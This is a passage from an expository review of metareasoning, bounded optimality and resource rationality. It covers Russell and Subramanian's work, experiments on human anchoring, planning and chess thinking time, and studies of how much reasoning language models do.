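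Finding the best policy usually takes too much computation, so Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy. It plans any number of computations ahead, but only about one option at a time. In the example with two tests, it would run both, since both concern B. In simulated problems with 25 options, it did significantly better than the other policies they tried, including the one that plans only one step ahead and several based on a bandit method.

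They then tested a simpler rule, based on the value of information, in 9×9 Go. They modified the program Pachi to use this rule to choose which immediate moves to simulate, but kept the bandit method for later moves. The modified program also stopped simulating when more simulations seemed worth too little, and saved the unused ones for later turns. It won up to 64% of games against Pachi's unmodified bandit engine, with the highest win rate at 10,000 simulations per move.

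That is a clear improvement, but the modified program differed in both how it chose simulations and when it stopped, so the result doesn't separate the two effects. Finding a good stopping threshold also took trial and error, because nobody knew how much a simulation was worth in terms of winning. Stopping early to save simulations for later turns helped most with a moderate budget. With a small budget it led to poor moves, and with a large one the saved simulations added little to later turns.

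## Bounded optimality: choosing the best program for a machine

A game program that chooses which positions to examine spends time on that choice, and it might do better to spend less. Any agent that weighs the cost of thinking faces the same problem, and the argument has no obvious end:

1. Finding the best act takes thought, which uses time and effort.
2. A rational agent should therefore choose how to think about the act, and for how long.
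3. Making that choice well also takes thought, which uses more time and effort.
4. The agent should therefore choose how to make that choice, and so on at every higher level.

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The first options are amounts of money. The saver can also choose a method for calculating the amount, such as a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast, and then a way of choosing between those methods. The same reason justifies adding each new set of options.

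*On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes the economist John Conlisk's version of the regress problem. Instead of solving a problem P, a decision-maker solves F(P), which takes into account the effort of solving P. But solving F(P) also takes effort, so they should solve F(F(P)), and so on. Das observes that researchers nearly always stop at F(P) and assume it is good enough.

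People do stop, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, describes the problem as explaining why stopping is rational. Part of the answer is that all the levels of thought together can't gain more than the value of perfect information, which is only 0.2 in the bet on pi. This is a good reason to stop early, but it doesn't determine which level the agent should stop at.

### When choosing how to think is the harder problem

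Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that choosing how to think can be very hard, even under generous assumptions. The regress therefore matters more than it would if the choice were always easy.

In one of their examples, a newspaper company has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much each hour of computing will save in each city. One of the best plans is to spend three hours on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. If the company had until 6 a.m., it would do best to spend all six hours on the third city, which saves 4. Dean and Boddy's rule gives each hour to the problem where it adds most, which works reliably only if each extra hour on a problem adds less than the one before. The rule fails here because the third city's sixth hour saves far more than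 its earlier ones. Real algorithms can behave like this if they need time to set up. When they do, finding the best way to divide time among many problems is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in NP.

Uncertainty about what the thinking will reveal also makes the choice hard. Suppose a robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig. Not digging is worth 1. Gold is worth 5 and has a 1/8 chance of being at its site. Silver is worth 3 and copper is worth 2, and each has a 1/2 chance of being at its site. The robot has five units of time for tests. The silver test takes three units and the others take two each. The silver and copper tests are always right, and the gold test is right 14 times out of 15.

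The robot should test for silver, then test for gold if the silver is there and for copper if it isn't. This plan averages 2.28, compared with 2.25 for the best plan that starts with copper and 2.23 for the best that starts with gold. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing what to test first is NP-hard in general. This holds even when each evaluation is trivial, with a single test enough to determine an option's value and only −1, 0 and 1 as possible values.

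The best first step can also depend on how many steps will follow. Another robot stands at the edge of a gap and must be certain whether the gap is a staircase, a hole or a canyon before it moves on. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for it to land. Choosing such tests is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as planning with partial information.

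These are worst-case results, and a company with three cities could try every division of its five hours. The results show that an agent can't assume the best way to think will be easier to find than the best act, but Conitzer and Sandholm don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning.

### Stopping the regress

The simplest way to stop the regress is to use a rule learned in advance. A doctor who treats every doubtful case of a dangerous condition doesn't need to think about how long to think, because applying the rule takes almost no effort. This stops the regress when the doctor has to act, but a bad rule would stop it too, and somebody had to choose the rule beforehand.

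The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that at some level the agent should stop deliberating and choose by satisficing. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that satisficing also requires decisions. The agent has to set an aspiration level, decide the order in which to look at options, and adjust the level as evidence comes in, and people often deliberate about all of these.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives a mathematical defense of economists who model people with limited reasoning as choosing the best way to decide. Critics find this inconsistent, since someone who can't find the best act may not be able to find the best way to decide either. In Lipman's example, one option pays $100. The other pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime, and $200 if it isn't. The chooser could try to find out with a calculator, but may not know how long this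 will take or whether the calculator can do it. They could also buy a book of algorithms, but may not know how useful it will be.

Lipman builds the list of the agent's options in stages, starting with the acts. The next stage adds every available procedure for learning about the acts, along with the agent's uncertainty about those procedures. The stage after that adds procedures for reducing this new uncertainty, and so on. He asks whether the list ever becomes complete, meaning that it contains every way the agent could learn more about anything on it. A complete list is a fixed point, because another stage would not change it.

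Stages 1, 2, 3 and so on generally don't include every procedure, even if they continue forever. A procedure that could use a computation from every stage belongs to none of them, because each stage lacks the computations that come later. Lipman therefore adds all such procedures after the whole infinite sequence and continues from there. He proves that the list eventually stops growing if there is a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. The agent then chooses the option it perceives as best from the complete list.

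Only the economist has to work through these stages, to describe the agent's options fully. Lipman therefore answers the charge of inconsistency, but his result isn't advice, because the agent's view of which option is best may be badly wrong. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* also questions whether a list extended beyond infinity describes a problem that any limited agent faces. Each further stage takes more effort to think about, and the benefits soon shrink.

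### Evaluating the program

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating an agent's program instead of its acts or thoughts. They compare four standards, which are easiest to see in a computer that plays tournament chess under a time limit.

No computer can meet the standard of perfect rationality, because finding the best move takes time. Calculative rationality requires only that the computer eventually return the move that was best when it started computing. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end meets this standard, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and so lose the game.

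Metalevel rationality requires the best combination of computations and action for each decision, where the computations must select the action. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's Type II rationality this way. In chess with a time limit on each move, the computer would have to examine whichever positions lead it to the best move before time runs out. This standard accounts for the time spent examining positions but not the time spent choosing which ones to examine.

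Bounded optimality requires the computer to run the best program available to it. The best program for a machine M is

argmax over l in L(M) of Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E),

where L(M) is the set of programs that M can run, E is a possible environment and p(E) is its probability. V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs program l in environment E. The sum is therefore the program's expected value, and "argmax" picks out the program for which it is highest.

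A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs. Very few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the highest expected score. A real machine can therefore always achieve bounded optimality in principle.

The regress doesn't arise, because V accounts for all the time the program uses, including time spent deciding what to think about. If a layer of metareasoning improves play by more than the lost time harms it, the program will play better with that layer than without it. The program doesn't have to justify its own design, and the design doesn't have to be elegant. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considered how a philosophy department might select doctoral students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating.

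### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

Russell and Subramanian studied a simple machine so that they could find a program they could prove was optimal. The machine's program is a list of rules. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from taking the action it recommends. The machine runs the rules in order and, when a deadline arrives, takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule that has finished.

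In their example, a quick rule has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, a medium rule has 0.5 and takes 5, and a slow rule has 0.7 and takes 7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds. If the machine runs all three in order, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds, so the slow rule is always too late. The deadline has a 0.5 chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds and a 0.3 chance of falling later, so the program scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

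The last column below shows what would happen if the quick rule had a quality of 0.3 instead:

| Program | Expected score | Expected score with a better quick rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Running all three rules beats running the slow rule alone, although the slow rule gives the best advice. But with the original numbers, the medium rule alone does just as well as all three. Running the quick rule first provides an answer of quality 0.2 during the 5 seconds while the medium rule runs, but it delays the medium rule's answer, of quality 0.5, by 2 seconds. These effects cancel out because both rules give 0.1 of quality per second of running time. With this kind of deadline, running a quick rule first helps only if it gives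 more quality per second than the rule it delays, as the better quick rule does.

A list of rules is useful only because the deadline is uncertain. If the machine's deadline is known, the best program is the single best rule that finishes in time. If each second carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time.

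With 40 rules there are 2⁴⁰ possible lists, or about a trillion, even after ruling out those in which a worse rule follows a better one. Russell and Subramanian found a method that builds the best list from the best shorter ones. If the rules take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, the method needs on the order of a million steps.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian applied this method to a simulated machine that reads zip codes and sends letters to bins. The deadline is the arrival of the next letter. A letter in the right bin is worth 1, and a letter in the wrong bin is worth 0. The machine can also reject a letter, which takes no time and has a fixed value. The available rules were 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that accuracy rises quickly, then levels off, so that a 1-second network is right 59% of the time, a 3-second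 one 93% and a 5-second one 99%.

They compared the best list of networks with the best single network and with two simpler policies. One policy picked the network that would finish before the next letter in 50% of cases, and the other used 90%. The best list and the best single network both earned the most per second when about six letters arrived each minute. At that rate, the list earned about 7% more than the single network on the same hardware. If the next letter arrives early, a machine with a list can use the answer from a short network instead of rejecting the letter it is working on.

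Each simpler policy did well only at some arrival rates. The 90% policy did badly when letters arrived every 3 seconds or less, and the 50% policy fell far behind when they arrived more than 5 seconds apart. In another test, Russell and Subramanian kept the average gap between letters at 20 seconds but made the gaps more variable. This hardly affected the best list, and its lead over the single network grew.

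The 7% figure depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so it doesn't measure the gain in any real sorting office. But the simulation shows that an agent facing unpredictable deadlines can gain from having several methods of different speeds, even when one of them is much more accurate than the others.

### Allowing for a faster machine

Researchers can rarely prove that a program is exactly optimal if it is more complicated than a list of rules. Computer scientists have a similar difficulty with running times, and they usually ignore constant factors. They care whether a sorting method's running time grows as n² or n log n, but not whether one version is twice as fast as another.

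Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. A program l has this property on machine M if there is some number k such that, for every rival program l′ and every sufficiently complex class of environments,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

Here kM is the same machine made k times faster, n measures how complex the environment is, and V* is the program's worst result in environments of that complexity. If a route planner on a machine three times faster always does at least as well as any rival on the original machine, however large the map, it is asymptotically bounded optimal with k = 3. A planner is not asymptotically bounded optimal if the speedup it needs keeps growing with the map, for example from ten times for 20 cities to a hundred times for 40 and a thousand times for 60.

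The definition assumes a faster machine rather than giving the program more time, because these programs control how long they run. It is most useful when k is small, since a program that needs a machine a billion times faster could satisfy the definition and still be useless.

This extra speed also lets the builder make one program that works for any deadline, using the same doubling of time limits that makes a contract algorithm interruptible. The builder joins, in sequence, good programs for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. With the three rules above, nothing finishes within 1 second, the quick rule is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow rule is best for 8. The universal program runs quick, quick, slow, then continues with the best rule for each doubled deadline.

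On a machine four times faster, the quick rule finishes after 0.5 seconds and the slow rule after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the list that runs the quick rule and then the medium rule reaches a quality of 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7 seconds. The universal program on the faster machine is therefore never behind this list. Russell and Subramanian prove that a machine four times faster is always enough if the joined programs are themselves the best for their deadlines.

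With that guarantee comes a lower score on the original machine, where the universal program scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best list, because it runs the quick rule twice and finishes the slow rule only after 11 seconds. The program also needs a signal to stop when the deadline arrives. If there is no such signal and each second lowers the score by a fixed amount, the designer has to supply an aspiration level.

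### Learning the rules

The designer of the mail sorter needed to know how good each network was. Russell and Subramanian prove that learning this from experience can give a program close to the best one. They imagine a learning method that produces one rule for each running time and estimates its quality. With probability at least 1 − δ, each rule is within ε of the best rule with that running time. With probability at least 1 − δ′, each estimate of quality is within ε′ of the truth. The designer then uses the estimates to build the list that looks best. If the truly best list has m rules, the expected value of the designer's list falls short by at most

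ε + 2ε′

with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ′). The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen list by ε′ and underrate a better one by ε′. If ε is 0.02, ε′ is 0.01, both δs are 0.001 and the best list has five rules, the result is within 0.04 of the best with 99% probability.

By the standard formula, estimating one network's accuracy this precisely takes about 38,000 letters, or just over four days at six letters a minute. That is practical for a sorting office. But the theorem also assumes that the designer knows the running times and how likely each deadline is, and that the mail doesn't change over time. The learning takes place outside the agent, so the time it uses doesn't lower the agent's score. Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent that does its own learning may never settle on a single best program. If it has too little memory, it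 may have to keep rewriting itself as its program goes out of date.

### Which machine and which problems?

A program is bounded optimal only for a particular machine, which is probably how a standard for real machines should work. If the machine in the three-rule example were twice as fast, the slow rule alone would score 0.46 and the medium rule alone 0.38, so the medium rule would no longer be among the best programs. Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will stay much the same over a wide range of machines, as long as the machine is neither so small that slight changes matter nor so powerful that it can compute the ideal decision.

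The dependence on the designer's probabilities is more troubling. The medium rule alone and the list that runs the quick rule and then the medium rule both score 0.25 if the deadline falls between 0 and 10 seconds. If the designer is wrong and the deadline always falls between 0 and 4 seconds, the medium rule alone never finishes and scores 0, while the list scores 0.1. Under the definition, these programs are equally good, but a designer who doubts the forecast has a reason to prefer the list.

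Das regards the choice of expected problems as one of two critical questions that bounded optimality leaves open. He suggests testing programs on problems that are as realistic as possible, which helps if the designer has access to such problems. The best program also depends on the range of tasks. An agent that holds conversations, orders food and buys plane tickets must share its memory and processing time among all three, so its best overall program may buy tickets in a way that would be a poor choice for a machine that only bought tickets. Das suggests that some human shortcuts may likewise be optimal for the brain as a whole.

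### Finding the best program

The other open question for Das is how to find the best program, which he expects to be intractable for any reasonably complex problem. It can be hard even for the simple machine with a list of rules. Russell and Subramanian report a result by John Binder that applies when designers can learn about the deadline only by asking how likely it is to have arrived by a particular time. In the worst case, the number of questions they need grows exponentially.

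Designers also have limited time and must choose how to search for a program. Das accepts that bounded optimality shifts the burden of rationality to the designer without removing it. But it makes more sense to do this work once than at every decision. A mail sorter that handles six letters a minute makes over three million decisions a year, so weeks of work on its program may be worthwhile even when an extra second of computation per letter would not be.

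Since designers can rarely prove that a program is the best, Das recommends using the best one known. His test is which algorithm we would choose if we had to hand control of our own behaviour in that area to an artificial agent. This gives up the original guarantee, but the definition still helps compare programs. If one program does better than another on the same machine and problems, the designer should use it, whether or not a better one exists.

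### Good programs and bad acts

The best program will sometimes produce a bad act. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference and meets a few other conditions. This may be a sensible way to choose, but the traveller may pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely satisfactory one at the top of the price range.

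Many writers follow Simon and say the booking is rational because a rational process led to it. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* argues that this view fails to distinguish mistakes from the policies that allow them. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They tend to take longer on this question than on easier versions, which suggests that they notice the risk of error. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a good policy on when to check will let some wrong answers through. The policy can be rational even though the reasoning and the answer it lets through are not.

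This description fits the case better, since people who see their mistake usually withdraw the answer rather than defend it. Bounded optimality is compatible with it, because the definition ranks programs and doesn't imply that each act of the best program is rational.

### Advice for the designer and advice for the agent

An agent can run the best program without knowing that it is the best, or even having goals of its own. Icard notes that the probabilities and utilities used to evaluate an agent need not belong to it. An engineer may set them for a system of valves and pumps that manages stormwater. In evolutionary explanations, utility may stand for something like an organism's number of offspring. Calling a program the best then means that the agent can do no better, given its capabilities and what counts as success.

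That is useful to an engineer, but "run the best program" does little to help a person who has to act now. People can design their own habits to some extent. Someone who often books hotels, for example, can ask which way of choosing works best over many trips, but they have to answer with the same limited mind that will later use the habit.

The bet on pi shows that the best program can be one that no designer could recommend. Suppose a machine must choose between the uncertain 1 and the certain 0.6 at each of a thousand fixed positions, all as remote as the original one. By the formula, its best program stores the thousand right digits, which takes 125 bytes. If half of those digits are 1s, this program averages 0.8 per bet, compared with 0.6 for always taking the certain option. But nobody could write this program, or tell it apart from one that stores a thousand wrong digits.

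If the positions could be anywhere among the first 10¹⁰⁰, a stored list would cover almost none of them, so always taking the certain 0.6 is probably close to the best that any small, fast program can do. But the designer can't prove this and has to rely, like the bettor, on the conjecture that no feasible method predicts remote digits better than chance. Choosing a program therefore also requires credences between 0 and 1 in mathematical claims that the designer can't settle.

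## Resource rationality: tests on people and language models

Resource rationality is the hypothesis that evolution, childhood and practice have given people ways of thinking that are close to the best their brains can run. The term also refers to a method of explaining behaviour that is based on this hypothesis.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, recommend the method because infinitely many mental processes could produce any given behaviour. A psychologist who assumes that the mind uses its resources well can set most of them aside. The method has five steps:

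1. Describe the problem the mind has to solve and the ideal solution.
2. State which mental operations are available, what they cost and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
3. Derive the strategy with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they differ, revise the problem, the operations or the costs and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

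In the third step, the researcher looks for

argmax over h in H of E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of running h],

where H is the set of strategies that the brain can carry out. This applies the value-of-computation formula to whole strategies, and it is bounded optimality for a single decision.

Suppose someone has to choose between two actions again and again, and earns a point for each choice of the better one. Their only mental operation is to imagine how things might turn out, and each imagined outcome, or sample, favours the better action 70% of the time. One sample therefore gives the right choice 70% of the time. With three samples, the majority is right if all three favour the better action (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78.4%. If acting takes 10 seconds, the number of points earned depends on how long a sample takes:

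| Samples per choice | Right choices | Points per minute, 1 second per sample | Points per minute, 0.2 seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 70% | 3.82 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 3.62 | 4.44 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 3.09 | 4.60 |

When samples are slow, it is best to take one and act, even though this gives the wrong choice 30% of the time. A person could also take two samples and add a third only if the first two disagree. This is as accurate as always taking three and uses an average of 2.42 samples, but it still earns only 3.79 points a minute.

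### The hypothesis and the norm

Suppose that each sample takes 0.2 seconds and an experimenter finds that people draw only one, although they could earn about 12% more by drawing seven. The hypothesis is then false of these people, but the result doesn't refute the norm that they should make the best use of their time.

Icard is interested in resource rationality as a norm as well as an explanation of behaviour. His claims about the best an agent can do within its limits usually follow from mathematics, so no experiment on people could refute them. Lieder and Griffiths, by contrast, present resource rationality as a "methodological device" and say they don't intend it as a new standard for judging people. They think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

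### One sample or a few memories?

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) uses the trade-off between taking more samples and deciding sooner to explain a puzzle about everyday predictions. In a 2006 study, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers closely matched those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knew the real distribution of baking times. But individual answers varied widely, and the share of people giving each answer roughly matched its probability. Each person seemed to recall or imagine one or two cakes and base their answer on those.

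A similar pattern appears when people learn to sort objects into two categories. The share of people who put a new object in category A is almost exactly the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign. But when more than 100 people each sorted seven test objects, most seemed to use only one or a few rules. Vul and colleagues argue that if samples take time, such quick and imperfect decisions can earn the most over a long period.

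In 2008 Mozer, Pashler and Homaei had already pointed out that the accurate predictions about cakes and lifespans were averages over many people. They built a simple model in which each person knows only a sample of cases. If two samples per person are enough to explain the answers, they argued, the account is no longer Bayesian in any interesting sense. Vul and colleagues can reply that a Bayesian with little time would also use few samples. But the predictions don't show that people were saving time, because someone who remembers only two cakes would give the same scattered answers however long they thought.

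The sampling account also doesn't fully explain the experiments Simon described, in which people predicted a random sequence that was 70% X. If people recalled one past symbol and guessed it again, they would guess X about 70% of the time, as they did. But always guessing X requires no sampling and is right more often. To explain the guesses, a researcher must also assume that people hadn't found this simpler rule or that they suspected a pattern.

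### Anchoring

People's estimates tend to stay too close to the number they start from, a bias called anchoring. For example, when asked what year George Washington became president, many Americans think of 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and adjust upwards, but not far enough to reach the right answer, 1789.

*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018), by Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman, derives this bias from the assumption that time is valuable. In its model, a person improves a first guess by a series of small adjustments. Each takes the same time, but later ones remove less error on average. In a simplified version, suppose each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error and is worth the effort only if it removes more than one year of error. If the first guess is 1776, which is 13 years too early, the first adjustment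 removes 2.6 years, the fifth removes 1.06 and a sixth would remove only 0.85. The person should therefore stop after five, at about 1785. If each adjustment took twice as much effort, it would have to remove more than two years of error, and the person should stop after two, at about 1781.

The four psychologists report that their model accounts for ten known findings about anchoring. They also tested it in two experiments, in which they controlled what people knew about the quantity they were estimating and charged them separately for time and for errors. People adjusted less when the charge for time was higher and more when the charge for errors was higher, whether they came up with the anchor themselves or were given it.

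These results count against the view that anchoring is a fixed flaw that incentives can't change. They are weaker evidence that people adjust by the *best* amount, because almost any theory in which people respond to incentives predicts changes in the same directions. Checking the amount requires knowing how much error each mental adjustment removes, which nobody can observe directly.

The model also largely takes the starting point as given. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimates were 25 and 45, respectively. The effort of adjusting can explain why people stopped early, but not why a sensible strategy would start from a number on a wheel.

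### Planning a route

Frederick Callaway and colleagues (2022) studied planning in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* by having people choose a route on a computer screen. Rewards were hidden along the way, and people could click to uncover them before setting off. Their clicks showed which parts of the route they considered, in what order, and when they stopped looking.

The best order for uncovering stops depends on where the large rewards and losses are. Suppose there are two routes, each with a near stop worth 1 or −1 and a far stop worth 10 or −10, all equally likely, and uncovering a stop costs 1. A person who uncovers one far stop takes that route if it shows 10 and the other route if it shows −10. This averages 5, or 4 after the cost. Uncovering one near stop instead averages 0.5, less than the cost of 1. If the large values were at the near stops, it would be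 better to look there first.

Real maps have many more stops, and looking at one can make it worth looking at another. Callaway and colleagues therefore treated planning as a sequence of decisions in which the value of a computation includes the later computations it makes possible, as Oh and Gobet (2025) explain in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*. Callaway's team found that familiar heuristics, such as always exploring the most promising route next, were nearly optimal in some environments but not in others. People changed how they planned to suit the environment, and their clicks broadly fitted the optimal model but no single heuristic.

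This is better evidence than a change in total effort, because the model also predicts where people will look. But people could get the same results by switching among learned heuristics, without doing anything like the optimal calculation. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) also note in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that experiments of this kind mainly track how people search for external information, not how they think things through. Callaway and colleagues found systematic departures from their model, which they thought might come from mental limits it left out.

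### Twelve million games of chess

Chess players have all the relevant information in front of them, so they don't spend their thinking time gathering facts. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019. They left out the openings, which players often prepare in advance.

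For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to find the moves that look best after a search one move deep and after a search to depth 15, at which Stockfish plays better than a grandmaster. The benefit of computation is how much the second move improves the chance of winning over the first, according to the deeper search. In one position, capturing a pawn with the queen looks best after the shallow search. The deeper search shows that this lets the opponent force checkmate and that offering to trade queens instead prevents it, so the benefit is large. If both searches lead to the same move, the benefit is zero.

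Players spent longer on moves when the benefit was larger, under all eleven of the site's standard time limits. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The relationship was weak, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 between benefit and thinking time within a game. It was stronger in better players, though Russek and colleagues call this difference modest.

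A player can't know the benefit of thinking beforehand, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, treating the value of each of the five most promising moves as uncertain. This predicted thinking time better, even in positions where the deeper search confirmed the first choice and thinking didn't help. A player choosing between two moves that look equally good has reason to check, even if the first choice proves right. However, the researchers set the amount of uncertainty by how much the deeper search changed each move's evaluation, which the player doesn't know beforehand either.

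They separately measured how much using up time lowers a player's chance of winning, by comparing how often players won with more or less time left on the clock. A few more seconds of thought lowered the chance by more when a player had already spent longer on the move, and this loss grew faster when little time was left. In one simple formula with this shape, spending t of the remaining T seconds lowers the chance of winning by (t/T)². Under this formula, a player with 60 seconds left should spend at most 12 seconds to find a move that raises the chance of winning by 0.04, and at most 24 seconds to find one that raises it by 0.16, so four times the benefit justifies only twice the time. With 120 seconds left, both limits double.

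Players' actual times followed the same general pattern, levelling off as the benefit rose and increasing with the time allowed, but the details fit less well. In a given type of game, the measured costs imply that players should speed up steadily as their time runs down, but they were slowest in the middle. The time allowed at the start also affected their speed, even when the time left and the benefit were the same.

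Russek and colleagues couldn't rule out that players simply take longer over harder decisions. In many tasks, response time rises more and more slowly as the number of options or the difficulty increases. This would produce the same levelling off if difficulty rises with the benefit of thinking. The researchers reply that the value of saving time also explains why players think longer in games with longer limits. The study shows that thinking time responds to the benefit of thinking and the value of saving time, but it doesn't show that players spend the best amount of time or how they decide when to stop.

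### Can a researcher make any behaviour look optimal?

Critics object that researchers can always make people's behaviour look optimal by adjusting their assumptions about how much time or effort thinking takes. In the sampling example, one is the best fixed number of samples if each takes between 0.64 and 4 seconds, and three is the best if each takes between 0.38 and 0.64 seconds. A researcher who infers the time per sample from the number of samples a person takes will therefore find both someone who always takes one and someone who always takes three perfectly rational, just as an economist can explain any house seller's threshold by choosing a suitable search cost.

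The remedy is to fix the costs before looking at the behaviour they are meant to explain. Lieder and his colleagues did part of this by charging for time and errors in the anchoring experiments, and Russek and colleagues did it by measuring the cost of time from players' results. Predictions can then fail, and Lieder and Griffiths report one that did. In the experiments, people judged which way most of a set of dots was moving and earned more the faster they gave right answers. They took longer than they would have with the strategy that earns the most per second.

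A defender of the model could add a dislike of making mistakes to it and call the extra time optimal. The method's fifth step allows such revisions, so a researcher needs to test the revised model on new data. If people do dislike mistakes, the strength of that dislike in the dots task should predict their behaviour in another task. Lieder and Griffiths also allow an analysis to end with a large gap between the model and the behaviour, provided the researcher has made a reasonable attempt to model the limits accurately. The method itself can't be false, although some of the models built with it are.

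Researchers can adjust both the penalty for computation and the set of operations they assume are available. The choice of operations matters just as much as the penalty, and it is harder to check. For example, guessing X only 70% of the time looks like a mistake if "always guess X" is on the list of strategies, but may look optimal if it isn't.

### Who finds the best strategy?

The other main objection is that finding the best strategy may be intractable. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve this problem when they make a decision, because evolution, development and learning have usually solved it already. Rich and colleagues' objection applies to this reply, since evolution and learning would also have had to search for a strategy that is too hard to find.

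Lieder and Griffiths partly accept this and offer a weaker definition, which requires a strategy to be the best only given the information that the person and their ancestors have gathered about the environment. They add that a mind may need heuristics for choosing its heuristics, and that nobody should expect people to be perfectly resource-rational. The weaker definition makes the hypothesis more believable but harder to test, because the researcher has to know what the mind has had a chance to learn.

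The claim that one sample is enough faces a similar difficulty. Vul and colleagues assume that a person can draw a sample that already takes the evidence into account. But drawing one can take far too many attempts if the evidence is very improbable, as in the party puzzle with 100 guests. Deciding after one sample saves time only if that sample is easy to get, so the account still depends on the problems people really face having helpful structure, as the tractable cognition thesis requires.

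### Training a language model to think less

Language models can also vary how much computation they use on a question by writing more or fewer steps of reasoning before they answer. The length of this reasoning is easy to measure in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

In 2024 Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues used the value of computation to train models to reason selectively. Oh and Gobet give the reward for a stretch of reasoning z on a question x with right answer y:

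reward = log p(y | z, x) − log p(y | x) − γ × length of z.

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.002. If 200 tokens of reasoning raise the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or 1.39, and the penalty is 0.40, for a reward of 0.99. On an easy question, the same 200 tokens might raise the probability from 0.95 to 0.99. The gain is 0.04, so the reward is −0.36 and the model would do better to answer immediately.

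Models trained with a penalty for length learned to reason briefly about easy problems and at greater length about hard ones. De Sabbata and colleagues reported that three models generated 20–37% fewer tokens with about the same performance. This shows that a length penalty can teach a model to avoid unnecessary reasoning, but not whether models do so without one.

### Does reasoning length follow difficulty?

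Hu and colleagues tested that with four models: DeepSeek R1 and V3, and the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. R1 and the Thinking version are reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to reason at length. In each of 3,000 puzzles, a model received several trials, each listing the values of 3 to 16 yes-or-no variables and an outcome. It had to find the two variables that determined the outcome by a given rule.

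One strategy is to check each pair of variables against all the trials. The other is to go through the trials one at a time and eliminate every pair that conflicts with the current trial. With 16 variables there are 120 pairs. Suppose that eight variables are "yes" in a trial with a positive outcome. If the rule is that both variables must be "yes", only 28 pairs remain after that trial. If the rule is that exactly one of them must be "yes", 64 remain, so eliminating pairs saves less work under this rule.

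The models mostly checked pair by pair when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination when there were more. They shifted less under the "exactly one" rule and its opposite, and the Qwen models hardly did so at all. The models wrote more when there were more variables or more trials. R1 remained almost perfectly accurate, while V3 became less accurate under the two harder rules as the number of variables grew.

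Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any explicit penalty for computation, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that these models adapt their strategy and the length of their reasoning to the puzzle. Almost any thorough method takes longer when there is more to check, and Hu and colleagues didn't compare the models' reasoning with the shortest reasoning that would have solved each puzzle. Some puzzles included up to five more trials than needed, so an efficient solver could often have stopped before using them all. The classification of strategies is also imperfect, because it was done by another language model that agreed with human labels on 86% of a test set.

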